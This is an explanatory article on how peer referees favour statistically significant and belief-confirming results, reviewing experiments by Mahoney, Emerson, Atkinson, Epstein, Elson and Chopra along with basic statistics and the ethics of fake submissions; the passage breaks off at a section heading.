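# How referees favour positive and belief-confirming results

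## What referees judge, and what counts as a preference for results

In peer review, experts judge research before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. These experts, called referees or reviewers, rate the work and advise whoever makes the decision. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied peer review by giving different referees the same paper with different findings written into it. In many of these experiments, referees rated a paper more highly when its result was statistically significant (roughly, larger than chance alone would usually produce) or agreed with what they already believed. How much these experiments show depends on what referees' scores measure and exactly what the experimenters changed.

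### From author to editor to referee

Authors send manuscripts to a journal, where an editor looks them over and rejects many without asking anyone else. The editor sends the rest to outside experts, often two or three for each paper, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. Each expert writes a report and recommends a decision. The editor reads the reports, which may well conflict, and then accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks the author to revise it.

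Referees' forms vary less than one might expect. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) ran what he took to be the first controlled experiment on journal refereeing. His referees rated topic relevance, methodology, data presentation, discussion and overall scientific contribution on a four-step scale from poor to good, then recommended acceptance, acceptance with minor revisions, acceptance with major revisions, or rejection. Reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are similar. As *ProReviewer* (2026) describes it, the reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, and scores their own confidence. Some of these items concern things the researchers could settle before they had any data, such as the question and the method. Others, above all contribution, depend on what the study found. The overall recommendation combines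 both kinds of judgement, and referees don't record how much weight they give each.

Review scores now also help to train and select programs that write research. In CycleResearcher, a system surveyed in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), one language model learns to imitate human referees' scores, and a second model that writes manuscripts is trained with those imitated scores as its reward. If referees favour certain results, a program trained on their scores may learn to produce those results.

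Referees seldom rerun the experiment or reanalyse the data. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of experiments on peer review, argues that nobody can observe a paper's true quality at the time of review, even when the study is complete. Referees predict it from indirect signs: the choice of methods, the coherence of the argument, and the fit with existing knowledge, which is one way a result can affect a judgement of quality. Boudreau therefore expects competent referees to disagree. Mahoney's referees predicted that their ratings would agree at about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30 for the recommendation and 0.03 for methodology. Because referees disagree so much, any study of what sways them needs a large sample.

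### A small trial, and what "significant" means

Suppose a school district tests a reading programme on 200 pupils, randomly assigning 100 to the programme and 100 to ordinary lessons. On a test at the end of the year, where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the programme group averages 5 points higher. Some gap would appear even if the programme had no effect, because random assignment will have put slightly stronger readers in one group or the other. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance gaps, and here it is 15 × √(2/100), or about 2.1 points.

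*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. That hypothesis is usually the null hypothesis, that the effect is zero. In the reading trial, the test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, which comes to about 2.4. If the programme had no effect, a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, would occur in roughly 2 trials out of 100, so p is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, which in this trial means a gap of about 4.2 points or more.

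Now suppose the gap had been 1 point. Then p is about 0.64, and the district has a null result: the data do not distinguish the effect from zero. This does not show that the programme does nothing, a conclusion Greenland and colleagues list among their 25 common misinterpretations. The reading trial's 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, show why. The interval runs from about −3.2 to 5.2 points in the null version and from 0.8 to 9.2 in the significant one, so each contains the other version's estimate. The intervals are equally wide, so the two results are equally precise. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers who see intervals are less inclined to say flatly that an effect exists or does not.

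The 5% line also separates results that are practically the same. A gap of 4.1 points gives p = 0.053 and a gap of 4.3 gives p = 0.043, but no teacher could notice the difference. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reprints the American Statistical Association's principle that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. With 20,000 pupils instead of 200, a gain of half a point would have reached the same p-value of 0.02.

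Statistical power is the probability, before a study begins, that it will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The reading trial has about 81% power if the programme really adds 6 points but only about 29% if it adds 3, so if the real gain is 3 points, a null result is more likely than a significant one. Referees therefore have a legitimate reason to be unimpressed by null results from small studies. But the two versions of the reading trial have the same power, so low power alone cannot explain why a referee would give the null version a lower mark for its methods.

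### Three preferences that one result can trigger

If referees prefer the version with the 5-point gain, they may do so because the result is significant, because they are specialists in reading who already thought the programme would work, or because they favour spending money on schools and want it to work. Separating these preferences takes different studies, because in this trial the same result is significant, expected and welcome.

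A laboratory adds a trace of zinc to a culture medium and measures whether this changes how fast a strain of yeast grows. The referee has no theory about zinc, thought both outcomes equally likely, and has no political stake in the result. One version of the paper reports a significant difference and the other a null result. A referee who rates the significant version higher shows only a preference for positive results.

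A referee has a confirmation preference if they give higher ratings to results that agree with what they already believe. To detect this preference, an experimenter has to keep statistical significance constant. Suppose a referee has argued for ten years that a certain songbird steers by the sun rather than by the earth's magnetic field. A study puts birds in an arena where the two cues point in different directions. In one version of the study the birds follow the sun, in the other they follow the field, and p is 0.01 in both.

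A congenial conclusion is one that suits the evaluator's political or social values, whether or not they predicted it. The clean case needs a referee with a hope and no forecast. She favours paying released prisoners a small monthly income because she thinks it decent, and she regards its effect on reoffending as a coin toss. One version reports that reoffending fell by 5 percentage points, the other that it rose by 5, again with p at 0.01 in both. (People like her are probably rare. Those who favour a policy tend to expect it to work, which makes this preference hard to study in isolation.)

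The preferences can also conflict. The null version confirms the beliefs of someone who always doubted the reading programme. Funders can also welcome a null result. Greenland and colleagues mention studies that found that nonsignificant results were more common in publications whose funders had a stake in the null hypothesis.

The word "positive" blurs these distinctions, because the best-known experiments use it in different senses. Mahoney drew his referees from a journal of behaviourist psychology, at a time when behaviourists strongly denied that rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it. His "positive" results agreed with the behaviourists, so his experiment is about confirmation. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial. The European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome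 bias in peer review* (2010), uses "positive" for the version that found a difference between treatments; the other version found none. That experiment is mainly about significance, though surgeons may also have expected or hoped for a difference.

### Why experimenters change only the result

One way to look for these preferences is to check a journal's records for whether papers with positive results are accepted more often, but such papers may also be larger or better studies. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared submitted manuscripts in this way and found that those with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published (95% interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds ratio was 1.30 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.96). Neither figure is statistically significant, and the results are compatible with either no preference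 or a substantial one. Adjustment can also account only for the differences between studies that were recorded.

A matched-manuscript experiment avoids this problem by having the experimenter write the paper. Mahoney invented a study in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles and then, weeks later, could play with the puzzles for no reward. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. Referees in the positive and negative groups even saw the same three curves on the same graph, except that Mahoney had swapped the data and labels of two of them, so that the children who had earned toys ranked highest in one version and lowest in the other. He assigned referees to versions at random, so their strictness and expertise did not affect which version they received. A difference in average ratings can therefore come only from the result or from chance. Chance matters more in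 small groups, and Mahoney had only 67 reviews across five versions of the paper. Boudreau doubts for that reason that the study can establish the size of any effect.

Experimenters can separate a preference for positive results from a preference for expected ones by varying the result and the forecast independently. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, showed 480 economists short descriptions of studies. One described an $8,000 grant to low-income students that raised the share completing a degree by either 1.1 or 6.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both cases, so that only the larger effect was significant. Two thirds of the descriptions, also chosen at random, included a forecast by other experts of either a large effect or almost none, so a null result could be either expected or surprising. However, only 3.4% of the invited economists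 completed the survey, and they judged a few paragraphs instead of a manuscript. The main question was how likely a journal would be to publish the study, which is partly a guess about other people. The forecast was also not necessarily what the respondent believed.

Another way to test for confirmation is to recruit referees from both sides of a dispute. If each side prefers the report that agrees with it, a difference in quality between the reports cannot explain both preferences. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue and found that they judged reports to be better when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs.

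Boudreau worries more generally that altering a manuscript's result may produce a paper that nobody would have written, because in real research the question, framing and findings develop together. If an introduction builds towards a breakthrough and a null result follows, a referee who marks the paper down could be reacting to the mismatch rather than to the null result. This worry seems less pressing for neutral summaries like those Chopra and colleagues used than for full manuscripts.

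### When a difference in ratings is a mistake

Even a flawless experiment of this kind shows only that the result affected the rating, not whether it should have. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Bias in peer review*, point out that calling something bias assumes an ideal of how review ought to work, often without stating it. Mahoney stated his ideal, which was that if the question is relevant and the method adequate, the result should interest scientists whatever it turns out to be. On that view, any difference in ratings between the versions is a fault. But one could also hold that journals exist to improve decisions, and Chopra and colleagues cite a formal model by Frankel and Kasy in which a journal with that aim should favour surprising findings. Ratings should then depend on results, but this would not justify a referee in favouring results that confirm their beliefs.

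A referee may be justified in giving identical methods different scores when the results differ, because the referee cannot see how carefully the team worked and the result may be a clue. If ten years of sound evidence indicate that the songbird steers by the sun, a report that it follows the magnetic field makes a wiring fault in the arena somewhat more likely. The yeast referee has less justification for marking down a null result. A clumsy laboratory can produce one by measuring badly, but bad measurement would normally show up as a larger standard error, which the experimenter can hold constant. The referee who hopes that the prisoners' income works has no such justification, because her hope is not evidence about reoffending.

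A preference among referees also differs from publication bias, which is the over-representation of some results in print, whoever causes it. Suppose twenty teams each test a useless reading programme. On average, one will get p ≤ 0.05 by chance. If only that team writes up its trial, the only published study will be wrong, even if its referees were indifferent to the result.

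## Preference for statistically significant results

The most detailed matched-manuscript evidence on whether working referees add to publication bias comes from orthopaedic surgery.

### An invented antibiotic trial

In 2008 and 2009 Emerson and colleagues sent referees at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* a paper about a made-up clinical trial. In the trial, surgeons gave every patient antibiotics before a joint replacement or spine operation, and gave a randomly chosen half of them antibiotics for another 24 hours afterwards. The paper had a positive version, in which one regimen did better than the other, and a null version, in which neither clearly did.

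Seth Leopold, a surgeon on the team, presented the results at a congress on peer review. Science News' *Journal bias* reported that the team chose this question because surgeons were still arguing about it and both answers were equally likely to affect how they treated patients. A common excuse for marking down a null result is that nobody can act on it, but in this case a surgeon who learns from a large enough trial that the extra day of antibiotics makes no difference can stop prescribing it.

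The team randomly assigned 238 referees to read either the positive or the null version of the paper, and 210 returned reviews. Of those who reviewed the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who reviewed the null version (p < 0.001).

Referees also scored the methods section, which was identical in both versions. It averaged 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the null version (p = 0.005), a difference Leopold found particularly troubling. A referee who thinks a null result is too dull to publish still has no reason to give its methods a lower score. The lower score would make sense only if the result indicated how carefully the team had carried out its plan.

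Both versions contained the same five planted errors in the same places. Referees of the null version reported an average of 0.85 errors, and referees of the positive version reported 0.41. Both groups missed most of the errors, which seems to be normal. Boudreau describes an experiment by Baxt and colleagues (1998) at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which 203 referees missed 68% of the major errors in a fake migraine trial. In another, by Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, referees mentioned about two of eight errors.

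Referees may have read the null version more carefully, but Boudreau points out, about Baxt's experiment, that such counts include only the errors a referee mentions in the report. A referee who has decided to reject a paper needs reasons and will probably list every error they noticed, while one who likes it may leave out a small mistake. An older Scandinavian experiment produced the same pattern without varying the paper's result. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, told Science News that his team had sent referees one paper either in English or in their own language. The referees rated the English version as stronger and missed more of the planted errors in it. Referees may therefore report fewer errors whenever they have a good overall impression of a paper, whatever caused it.

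The preference was much stronger at one of the orthopaedic journals than at the other. In the figures that Leopold presented before publication, 98% of referees at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* recommended the positive version and 71% the null version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics* the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With around 50 referees in each group, a gap of 7 points has a standard error of about 5, so the referees at *Clinical Orthopaedics* may have had no preference at all or one of up to about 16 points. The two journals' gaps, 27 points and 7, are further apart than chance alone would usually put them, so the journals probably did differ. (At the journal with the larger gap, Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found that real submissions with positive and nonpositive results had similar acceptance rates, so a preference among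 referees need not show up in a journal's decisions.)

The effect of this gap in referees' recommendations depends on how the editor uses their reports. Suppose an editor consults two referees who judge independently, and accepts a paper only if both recommend it. With the percentages from *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the editor would accept the positive version about 96% of the time and the null version about 50%. If one favourable report were enough, the editor would accept the null version about 92% of the time and the positive version almost always.

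### When a result just misses significance

Emerson's referees saw either a clear difference or no clear difference, but Atkinson, Furlong and Wampold (1982), in *Statistical Significance, Reviewer Evaluations, and the Scientific Process*, also tested a result that approached significance. They asked 101 consulting editors of two psychology journals, who regularly referee for them, to evaluate a manuscript that existed in three versions. The result was significant in one, approached significance in another and was clearly nonsignificant in the third. The editors were more than three times as likely to recommend rejection when the result was nonsignificant as when it was significant, and the version that approached significance fared no better than the nonsignificant one.

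As in the reading trial, a near miss can provide practically the same evidence as a result just past the significance threshold. If the consulting editors had been weighing the strength of the evidence, their judgement of the near miss should have fallen between their judgements of the other two versions, and close to that of the significant one unless that version had a much smaller p-value. Instead, they seem to have judged the versions by whether the result was significant. Chopra and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Brodeur and colleagues of real submissions, in which referees' recommendations also depended on whether results passed the conventional thresholds.

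Atkinson and colleagues tested the claim, made in defence of journals, that published studies are better designed than rejected ones. But the consulting editors' ratings of the research design also varied with statistical significance, even though the design was the same in every version. An editor who justified a rejection by citing a low design rating would therefore be relying on a rating that the result had already affected. Similarly, when researchers analyse a journal's records and adjust for the quality of the papers, the adjustment may remove part of the preference they are looking for if the people who scored quality knew the results.

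### Epstein's fabricated papers and the ethics of deceiving journals

William Epstein, an independent consultant in social policy, tested journals' decisions as well as referees' opinions. According to *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing* (Serebnick, 1991), he submitted a made-up article to 146 journals in social work and related fields. In half the copies a social worker's intervention improved an asthmatic child's condition, in the other half it had no effect, and the positive version did better.

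NCCPR's *The naked emperors of social work* (2009), a blog post by an advocacy group that campaigns against needlessly taking children into foster care, gives acceptance rates of 53% for the positive version and 14% for the negative one. It describes the intervention as removing asthmatic children from their parents. The figures need some caution because NCCPR used them to argue that social work scholars favour removal, and it does not say how many journals they are based on. In *Confirmational Response Bias among Social Work Journals* (1990), Epstein himself called the quantitative evidence of bias tentative and put more weight on the content of the referees' comments. He judged few of the reviews from social work journals to be knowledgeable, scientifically astute or objective, and thought the best ones came from journals outside the field or with roots in other disciplines.

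It's also hard to know which preference Epstein's journals were showing. A social work journal might favour the positive version because it reported an effect, because the editors already believed that social work helps, or because they wanted it to. Epstein said he was looking for a tendency to accept articles that confirm the value of social work. A version in which the intervention made the asthma significantly worse would have helped to separate a preference for significance from the other two, because editors who only cared about significance should have liked it as much as the positive version.

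A survey of social workers has the same ambiguity, but it showed that people can prefer positive findings and still have some ability to judge research. Researchers gave a national sample of members of the National Association of Social Workers a summary of a hypothetical study of whether casework was effective, and varied the study's design and findings. The members distinguished good designs from bad ones, but they also rated the study's quality differently depending on whether the findings were positive or negative.

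More than a decade later, Epstein tried again in *Confirmational Response Bias and the Quality of the Editorial Process* (2004). He sorted 31 social work journals by prestige, split them at random into two groups, and sent them positive and negative versions of two papers. He recorded how long each journal took to respond, and four judges compared the quality of the reviews with a good review from a prestigious journal of clinical psychology. This design is better suited to studying the quality of reviewing than bias, because with about 15 journals in each group, even a gap of 53% against 14% on one paper would fail to reach significance about a third of the time.

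The journals in the first experiment had not agreed to take part, and some of the editors were furious. A group led by John Schuerman, editor of *Social Service Review*, filed a complaint with the National Association of Social Workers, of which Epstein was a member. They accused him of deceiving the editors and not getting their informed consent. The association's code of ethics required social workers to avoid deceit and to obtain voluntary, informed consent from research participants, so on a plain reading he had broken it.

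Schuerman accepted that some research can go ahead without consent if its benefits outweigh its harms. In passages from the *New York Times* that NCCPR reproduces, he said the harms were the time taken from busy editors, referees and staff, and the embarrassment of editors who had accepted the paper. An editor at his own journal had caught the paper after noticing that Epstein had copied part of it from an earlier article. The complaint about time is the stronger one, because refereeing takes hours and people at many journals spent those hours on a paper that could never be useful to anyone. The embarrassment is harder to blame on Epstein, since an editor who accepts a bad paper has some reason to be embarrassed whoever wrote it.

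Epstein's defenders replied that nobody could run the experiment with informed consent, because editors would treat a paper differently if they knew it was fake. They also argued that consent rules exist to protect people more vulnerable than journal editors. In December 1988 the board that heard the case found that Epstein had violated two sections of the code. He appealed, and the association's executive committee cleared him, calling the case a disagreement about research methodology. Commenting on the charges, Mahoney revealed that three editors had tried to have him fired or denied tenure after his own experiment, as Serebnick recounts.

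Researchers can take a middle course between full consent and none by warning referees of a test without giving full details. Before sending out their fake migraine paper in 1994, Baxt and colleagues wrote to tell all the journal's referees that the journal would soon assess their performance. They let the referees opt out but did not say what the assessment was or when it would happen. Emerson and colleagues similarly told referees that a test manuscript might arrive within the next year. Such warnings answer most of the objection about consent and some of the objection about time. However, referees who know that a test is coming may be more careful than usual. If greater care weakens the preference for significant results, Emerson's figures understate that preference in ordinary refereeing.

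### A smaller difference at a conference

Experiments can also waste less of referees' time by giving them less to read. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, report an experiment on the referees of a psychology conference they organised in 2015. They wrote a dummy abstract and sent it to the referees alongside the real submissions. Each referee saw, at random, either a significant or a nonsignificant result. The abstract also presented the work as either an original study or a replication, which made four versions.

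*Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, by the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, reports that among 127 referees, the version with significant results scored about 1 point higher out of 10 on the overall recommendation (p = 0.039). Referees did not rate original studies any differently from replications.

Elson and colleagues found some evidence of a small bias and concluded that it probably had little effect on which abstracts the conference accepted. A shift of one point changes the decision only for abstracts already near the cut-off. But the experiment doesn't estimate the size of the bias precisely. A difference of 1 point with a p-value of 0.039 implies a standard error of about half a point, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to nearly 2 points, and the bias could be negligible or large enough to get a borderline abstract rejected.

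The abstracts were limited to 300 words, which could have made the preference look larger or smaller than it is at journals. Neuroskeptic points out that referees had little else to judge, so they may have paid more attention to the findings than they would in a full manuscript. If so, the preference at journals should be smaller. However, an abstract also gives referees little to criticise. A referee who dislikes the null version of a full paper can list weaknesses in its methods, as Emerson's referees may have done, and use them to justify a worse recommendation. If this is an important part of how the preference works, an experiment with abstracts won't detect it.

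The study probably underestimates the preference because of who its referees were. Elson and colleagues described the division of psychologists behind the conference, and its leaders at the time, as fairly progressive about open science, a movement that campaigns for the publication of null results. The organisers had also invited a pseudonymous critic of scientific publishing to give the keynote. Referees who have heard a lot about publication bias may make an effort to be fair to null results. The significant version still scored higher, which suggests that awareness of the problem does not remove it, although this is far from certain with a p-value so close to 0.05. The result is a poor guide to how much the preference matters among referees who have never thought about the problem.

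### Why economists mark down null results

These experiments provide little evidence about why null results get lower ratings. Chopra and colleagues gave up some realism to find out. They asked 480 economists to each judge four descriptions from a set of five adapted from real research. They randomly varied the result, the forecast, and the researchers' seniority and university, but kept the sample size and standard error the same.

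The economists thought a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.2), or about a quarter. They rated the null versions 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance. They expected other researchers to rate them lower still, by 0.46 standard deviations for quality and 0.42 for importance.

The penalty was about as large among journal editors, highly cited economists and specialists in econometrics as among PhD students, so inexperience does not explain these ratings. Respondents also do not seem to have guessed the survey's purpose and answered to suit it. Chopra and colleagues got similar estimates using only the first description each person read, before anyone could compare descriptions and see what was changing.

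The economists thought that studies with null results were less likely to be published, and they also rated them lower in quality. They thought that studies by PhD students or from lower-ranked universities were less likely to be published too, but didn't rate those studies lower in quality, so they could distinguish a study's quality from its chances of publication.

The publication penalty for a null result was 6.3 percentage points larger when experts had forecast a large effect than when there was no forecast (95% interval 1.1 to 11.4). A forecast of almost no effect made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that journals penalise null results for being unsurprising, because a null result is more surprising when experts expected a large effect. The economists seem to have believed that journals are hardest on null results that contradict the experts, which looks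 like a preference for confirmation on top of the preference for significance. This evidence is less secure than the main result, because the difference between the effects of the two forecasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.073).

A null result may instead make readers suspect that the study was badly done. If readers infer a hidden flaw because they expected an effect, a forecast of a large effect should lower their ratings of the study's quality further. Chopra and colleagues found no significant change in those ratings and took this as evidence against the explanation, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 0.41 standard deviations to a gain of 0.24, so the forecast could have doubled the penalty in quality ratings without the survey detecting it.

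They also tested the same idea another way. Readers presumably know less about the quality of work by students or by researchers at lower-ranked universities, so a null result should damage the reputation of that work more. The damage varied little with who had done the study, although these comparisons are also imprecise.

How the descriptions presented uncertainty had a clearer effect. Half the economists saw a standard error and half saw a p-value. For example, the null version of the study on grants to low-income students reported a rise of 1.1 percentage points with either "standard error 2.9" or "p-value = 0.73". A reader who knows the estimate can roughly calculate either number from the other. Yet the penalty to quality ratings was 0.34 standard deviations larger with p-values (95% interval 0.10 to 0.58), at about 0.55 compared with about 0.2 with standard errors. The penalty to publication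 chances was 3.7 percentage points larger with p-values, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

If the economists had been reasoning only from the evidence, it should have made almost no difference whether results were reported with p-values or standard errors. A p-value shows immediately whether a result is statistically significant, whereas with a standard error readers have to divide the estimate by it to find out. The larger penalty with p-values suggests that part of the preference is a reaction to the label "significant" or "not significant".

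Chopra and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether readers misjudge precision. They asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists to rate how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The respondents rated null results 1.27 standard deviations lower than significant ones, although the standard errors and sample sizes were the same. This is by far the largest effect on any rating in their study, and the respondents were clearly mistaken if "precise" has its usual meaning.

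There's a more charitable reading. Some respondents may have taken the question to be about precision relative to the size of the effect. A standard error of 2.9 is less than half of an estimate of 6.6 but more than twice an estimate of 1.1. Even so, a referee who thinks this way is in danger of counting the small estimate twice, once as a disappointing result and again as a flaw in the study. (*The Economic Journal*, one of the journals whose decisions the economists had to predict, published the study in 2024.)

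### How large the preference is

The results of these experiments are in different units, but they are easier to compare after dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. Chopra and colleagues report their effects on ratings in this form. For Emerson's methods scores and the conference abstracts, the p-values and numbers of referees are enough for a rough calculation.

| Experiment | What people read | What they judged | Advantage of the significant version, in standard deviations |
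|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues | Full manuscript | Methods | about 0.4 |
| Emerson and colleagues | Full manuscript | Whether to publish | about 1.1 |
| Elson and colleagues | 300-word abstract | Overall recommendation | about 0.4 |
| Chopra and colleagues | Short description | Quality | 0.37 |
| Chopra and colleagues | Short description | Importance | 0.33 |
| Chopra and colleagues | Short description | Precision | 1.27 |

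The figure for Emerson's recommendations depends on the extra assumption that each referee has an underlying opinion of the paper and recommends publication if that opinion is above some threshold. Atkinson's and Epstein's experiments are missing because a ratio of rejections, or acceptance rates without the numbers of journals, can't be converted in the same way with any confidence.

People rated methods and quality about 0.4 standard deviations higher when the results were statistically significant, whether they read a whole manuscript or a few paragraphs. If one picked a referee at random from each group, the one who read the significant version would give the higher score about 60% of the time. The preference is therefore real but small compared with the ordinary disagreement between referees. The experiments agree this closely partly by luck, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.1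 to 0.7 for Emerson's methods scores and from almost zero to 0.7 for the conference.

Neuroskeptic writes that earlier experiments generally found larger effects than the one at the conference. In Emerson's experiment, this was true of the effect on recommendations, but the effect on methods scores was about the same size as the effect at the conference. Recommendations might well move more than methods scores, because they also reflect how interesting and important the referee finds the paper. But the estimated effect on recommendations, 1.1, depends heavily on the three or so referees who turned down the positive version. If six had done so, it would be about 0.8.

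The large numbers of referees also make these experiments look more general than they are. Emerson's 210 referees all judged the same antibiotic trial, and Elson's 127 all judged the same abstract. Adding referees improves the estimate of the preference for that one text, but it does not show whether another topic, or a differently written null result, would have produced the same gap. Chopra and colleagues provide better evidence of generality because the penalty was similar across all five of their descriptions, but those were all in economics, and only a small fraction of the economists they invited took part.

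Neuroskeptic counted only a handful of experiments like Elson's before 2020. Boudreau, reviewing work published through 2025, found 52 experiments on peer review, but many were about other matters, such as anonymity and the choice of referees. Researchers have tested too few manuscripts to know how much the preference varies between fields, or whether it has weakened as more referees have learned about publication bias.

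## Preference for results that confirm the referee's theory

Mahoney's 1977 experiment, unlike Epstein's, could separate a preference for expected results from a preference for significant ones, because the two main versions of his paper both reported an effect, but in opposite directions.

### Five versions of a paper about rewards

Mahoney came to the subject from clinical psychology. A depressed patient who thinks he is helpless may notice his failures and disregard his successes, and Mahoney suspected that scientists treat evidence about their theories in much the same way. (In an earlier test of reasoning he had compared 30 scientists with 15 Protestant ministers, and the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often.)

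He chose 75 people from the 1974 list of guest reviewers at the behaviourist *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* and divided them into five groups of 15. He asked them to referee a short paper, supposedly for a volume on behaviour modification, and 67 sent back a review.

In the invented study of puzzles and toy prizes, one group of children could win prizes for four weeks, a second group had the same puzzles without prizes, and a third had no puzzles. After a six-week break, all three groups had the puzzles without prizes for four weeks. If rewards undermine children's interest, the first group should have done worst in this final period.

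In the version that supported behaviourism, the rewarded children did best and the children who had played without prizes did worst. The contrary version swapped the results of those two groups, so the gap between them was the same size.

A third group of referees read only the introduction and methods, and Mahoney told them that the editor would assess the rest when it arrived. The last two groups read ambiguous results, in which one set of children was ahead of another but losing ground. The discussion in one version argued that rewards had not undermined the children's interest, and the discussion in the other argued that they had.

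Mahoney scored each item 0, 2, 4 or 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept.

| Version | Referees | Methodology | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports behaviourism | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicts behaviourism | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
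| No results shown | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous, discussion supports | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous, discussion contradicts | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

All five groups rated the topic about equally relevant. But referees rated identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported behaviourism, and their recommendations were 1.4 points more favourable. One referee of the supportive version wrote, "I find little to criticize," while a referee of the contrary version wrote that the paper had so many problems it was difficult to know where to begin.

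Among the referees of these two versions, ratings of methodology correlated with recommendations at 0.94. Mahoney suggested a halo effect, in which referees form one opinion of a paper and let it influence every rating.

Referees who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, slightly above the figure for the supportive version and well above the figure for the contrary one. On this comparison, referees marked the paper down heavily for contradicting their views but did not mark it up for supporting them. It is hard to be sure that the preference works this way, because the referees who saw no results may have been giving an unfinished paper the benefit of the doubt. Several of them complained about having to review half an article. One suggested that the results would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children got worse, which is the result Mahoney assumed a behaviourist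 would resist.

The ambiguous versions did worst of all, and a supportive discussion didn't help them. The paper that interpreted its unclear data in favour of behaviourism scored 0.5 on the recommendation, against 1.4 for the one that interpreted them the other way, a difference that was not significant. If referees had simply been backing their own side, the friendly interpretation should have earned some credit. They seem to have reacted to the data, and to have disliked unclear data at least as much as unwelcome data. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the ambiguous papers had a discussion section and the other versions did not, which gave referees one more thing to criticise.)

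The error in the last column was an accidental typing mistake. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve. The problem was mentioned by 3 of the 12 referees of the supportive version, compared with 10 of the 14 referees of the contrary version. As with Emerson's planted errors, the difference may only mean that referees leave small mistakes out of favourable reports.

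Mahoney's other groups allow a rough check of that explanation. If referees simply list more faults when they dislike a paper, those who read the ambiguous versions should have reported the error most often, since they gave the worst recommendations, but only 11 of 27 reported it. Perhaps referees read more closely when a conclusion is unwelcome than when it is muddled, but these numbers are so small that the whole pattern could be partly luck.

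### How much weight Mahoney's numbers can bear

The comparison between the supportive and contrary versions depends on 26 reviews. For methodology, a test for any difference among the five groups gave F = 1.35, and chance would produce a value that high about one time in four. Mahoney had planned to compare the supportive and contrary versions before he saw the data, so he was entitled to test that difference separately. The difference in methodology ratings was barely significant (t = 2.06, where about 2.00 was needed), and he tested five ratings this way. The differences in data presentation, scientific contribution and recommendation were somewhat clearer.

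The paper's confidence intervals are also wrong, at least in the transcription that New York University's business school hosts. An interval for a difference should be centred on that difference, which is 1.8 points for methodology. The interval given runs from 0.34 to 3.78, so it is centred on 2.06, the t value. All ten intervals in the table have the same fault, so a copying error is unlikely. With the same widths but the correct centres, the intervals would run from about 0.1 to 3.5 points for methodology and from about 0.1 to 2.7 for the recommendation.

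Both differences are about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the advantage that significant results gave to the methods scores in Emerson's experiment. But the estimates are so uncertain that the true preference could be smaller than Emerson's or several times as large.

Mahoney also inferred his referees' beliefs about rewards from their connection with one journal, without asking them. If some accepted the argument against rewards, or had no opinion, the experiment would understate the preference among convinced behaviourists. A more serious problem is that he had no referees from the opposing camp. He took some care to make the paper neutral, and gave every version the same list of references, half supportive of behaviour modification and half critical. Even so, the contrary results may have looked odd to any psychologist, whatever their theory.

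Mahoney's "negative" paper reported a clear effect rather than a null result, a distinction later writers have sometimes blurred. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, described the experiment as showing a bias against negative and mixed findings, and called it consistent with earlier work, including Sterling's 1959 study of significance tests in journals.

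Cicchetti also pointed out that agreement between referees can be a misleading sign of quality. If all the referees of a paper share a preference, they will agree more often, and their judgements will look more reliable while becoming less accurate. Mahoney had made much the same point about training referees to agree.

He and his colleagues published a second experiment in 1978, on influences unrelated to results. As Cicchetti recounts, they sent 68 volunteer referees from two behaviourist journals papers that differed only in their fictitious author. Referees rated the paper as more innovative and more publishable when the author cited his own forthcoming publications. The prestige of the author's university made no significant difference, but none of the four universities was known for behaviourist psychology, so their general prestige may have meant little to these referees.

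### Referees from both sides of a dispute

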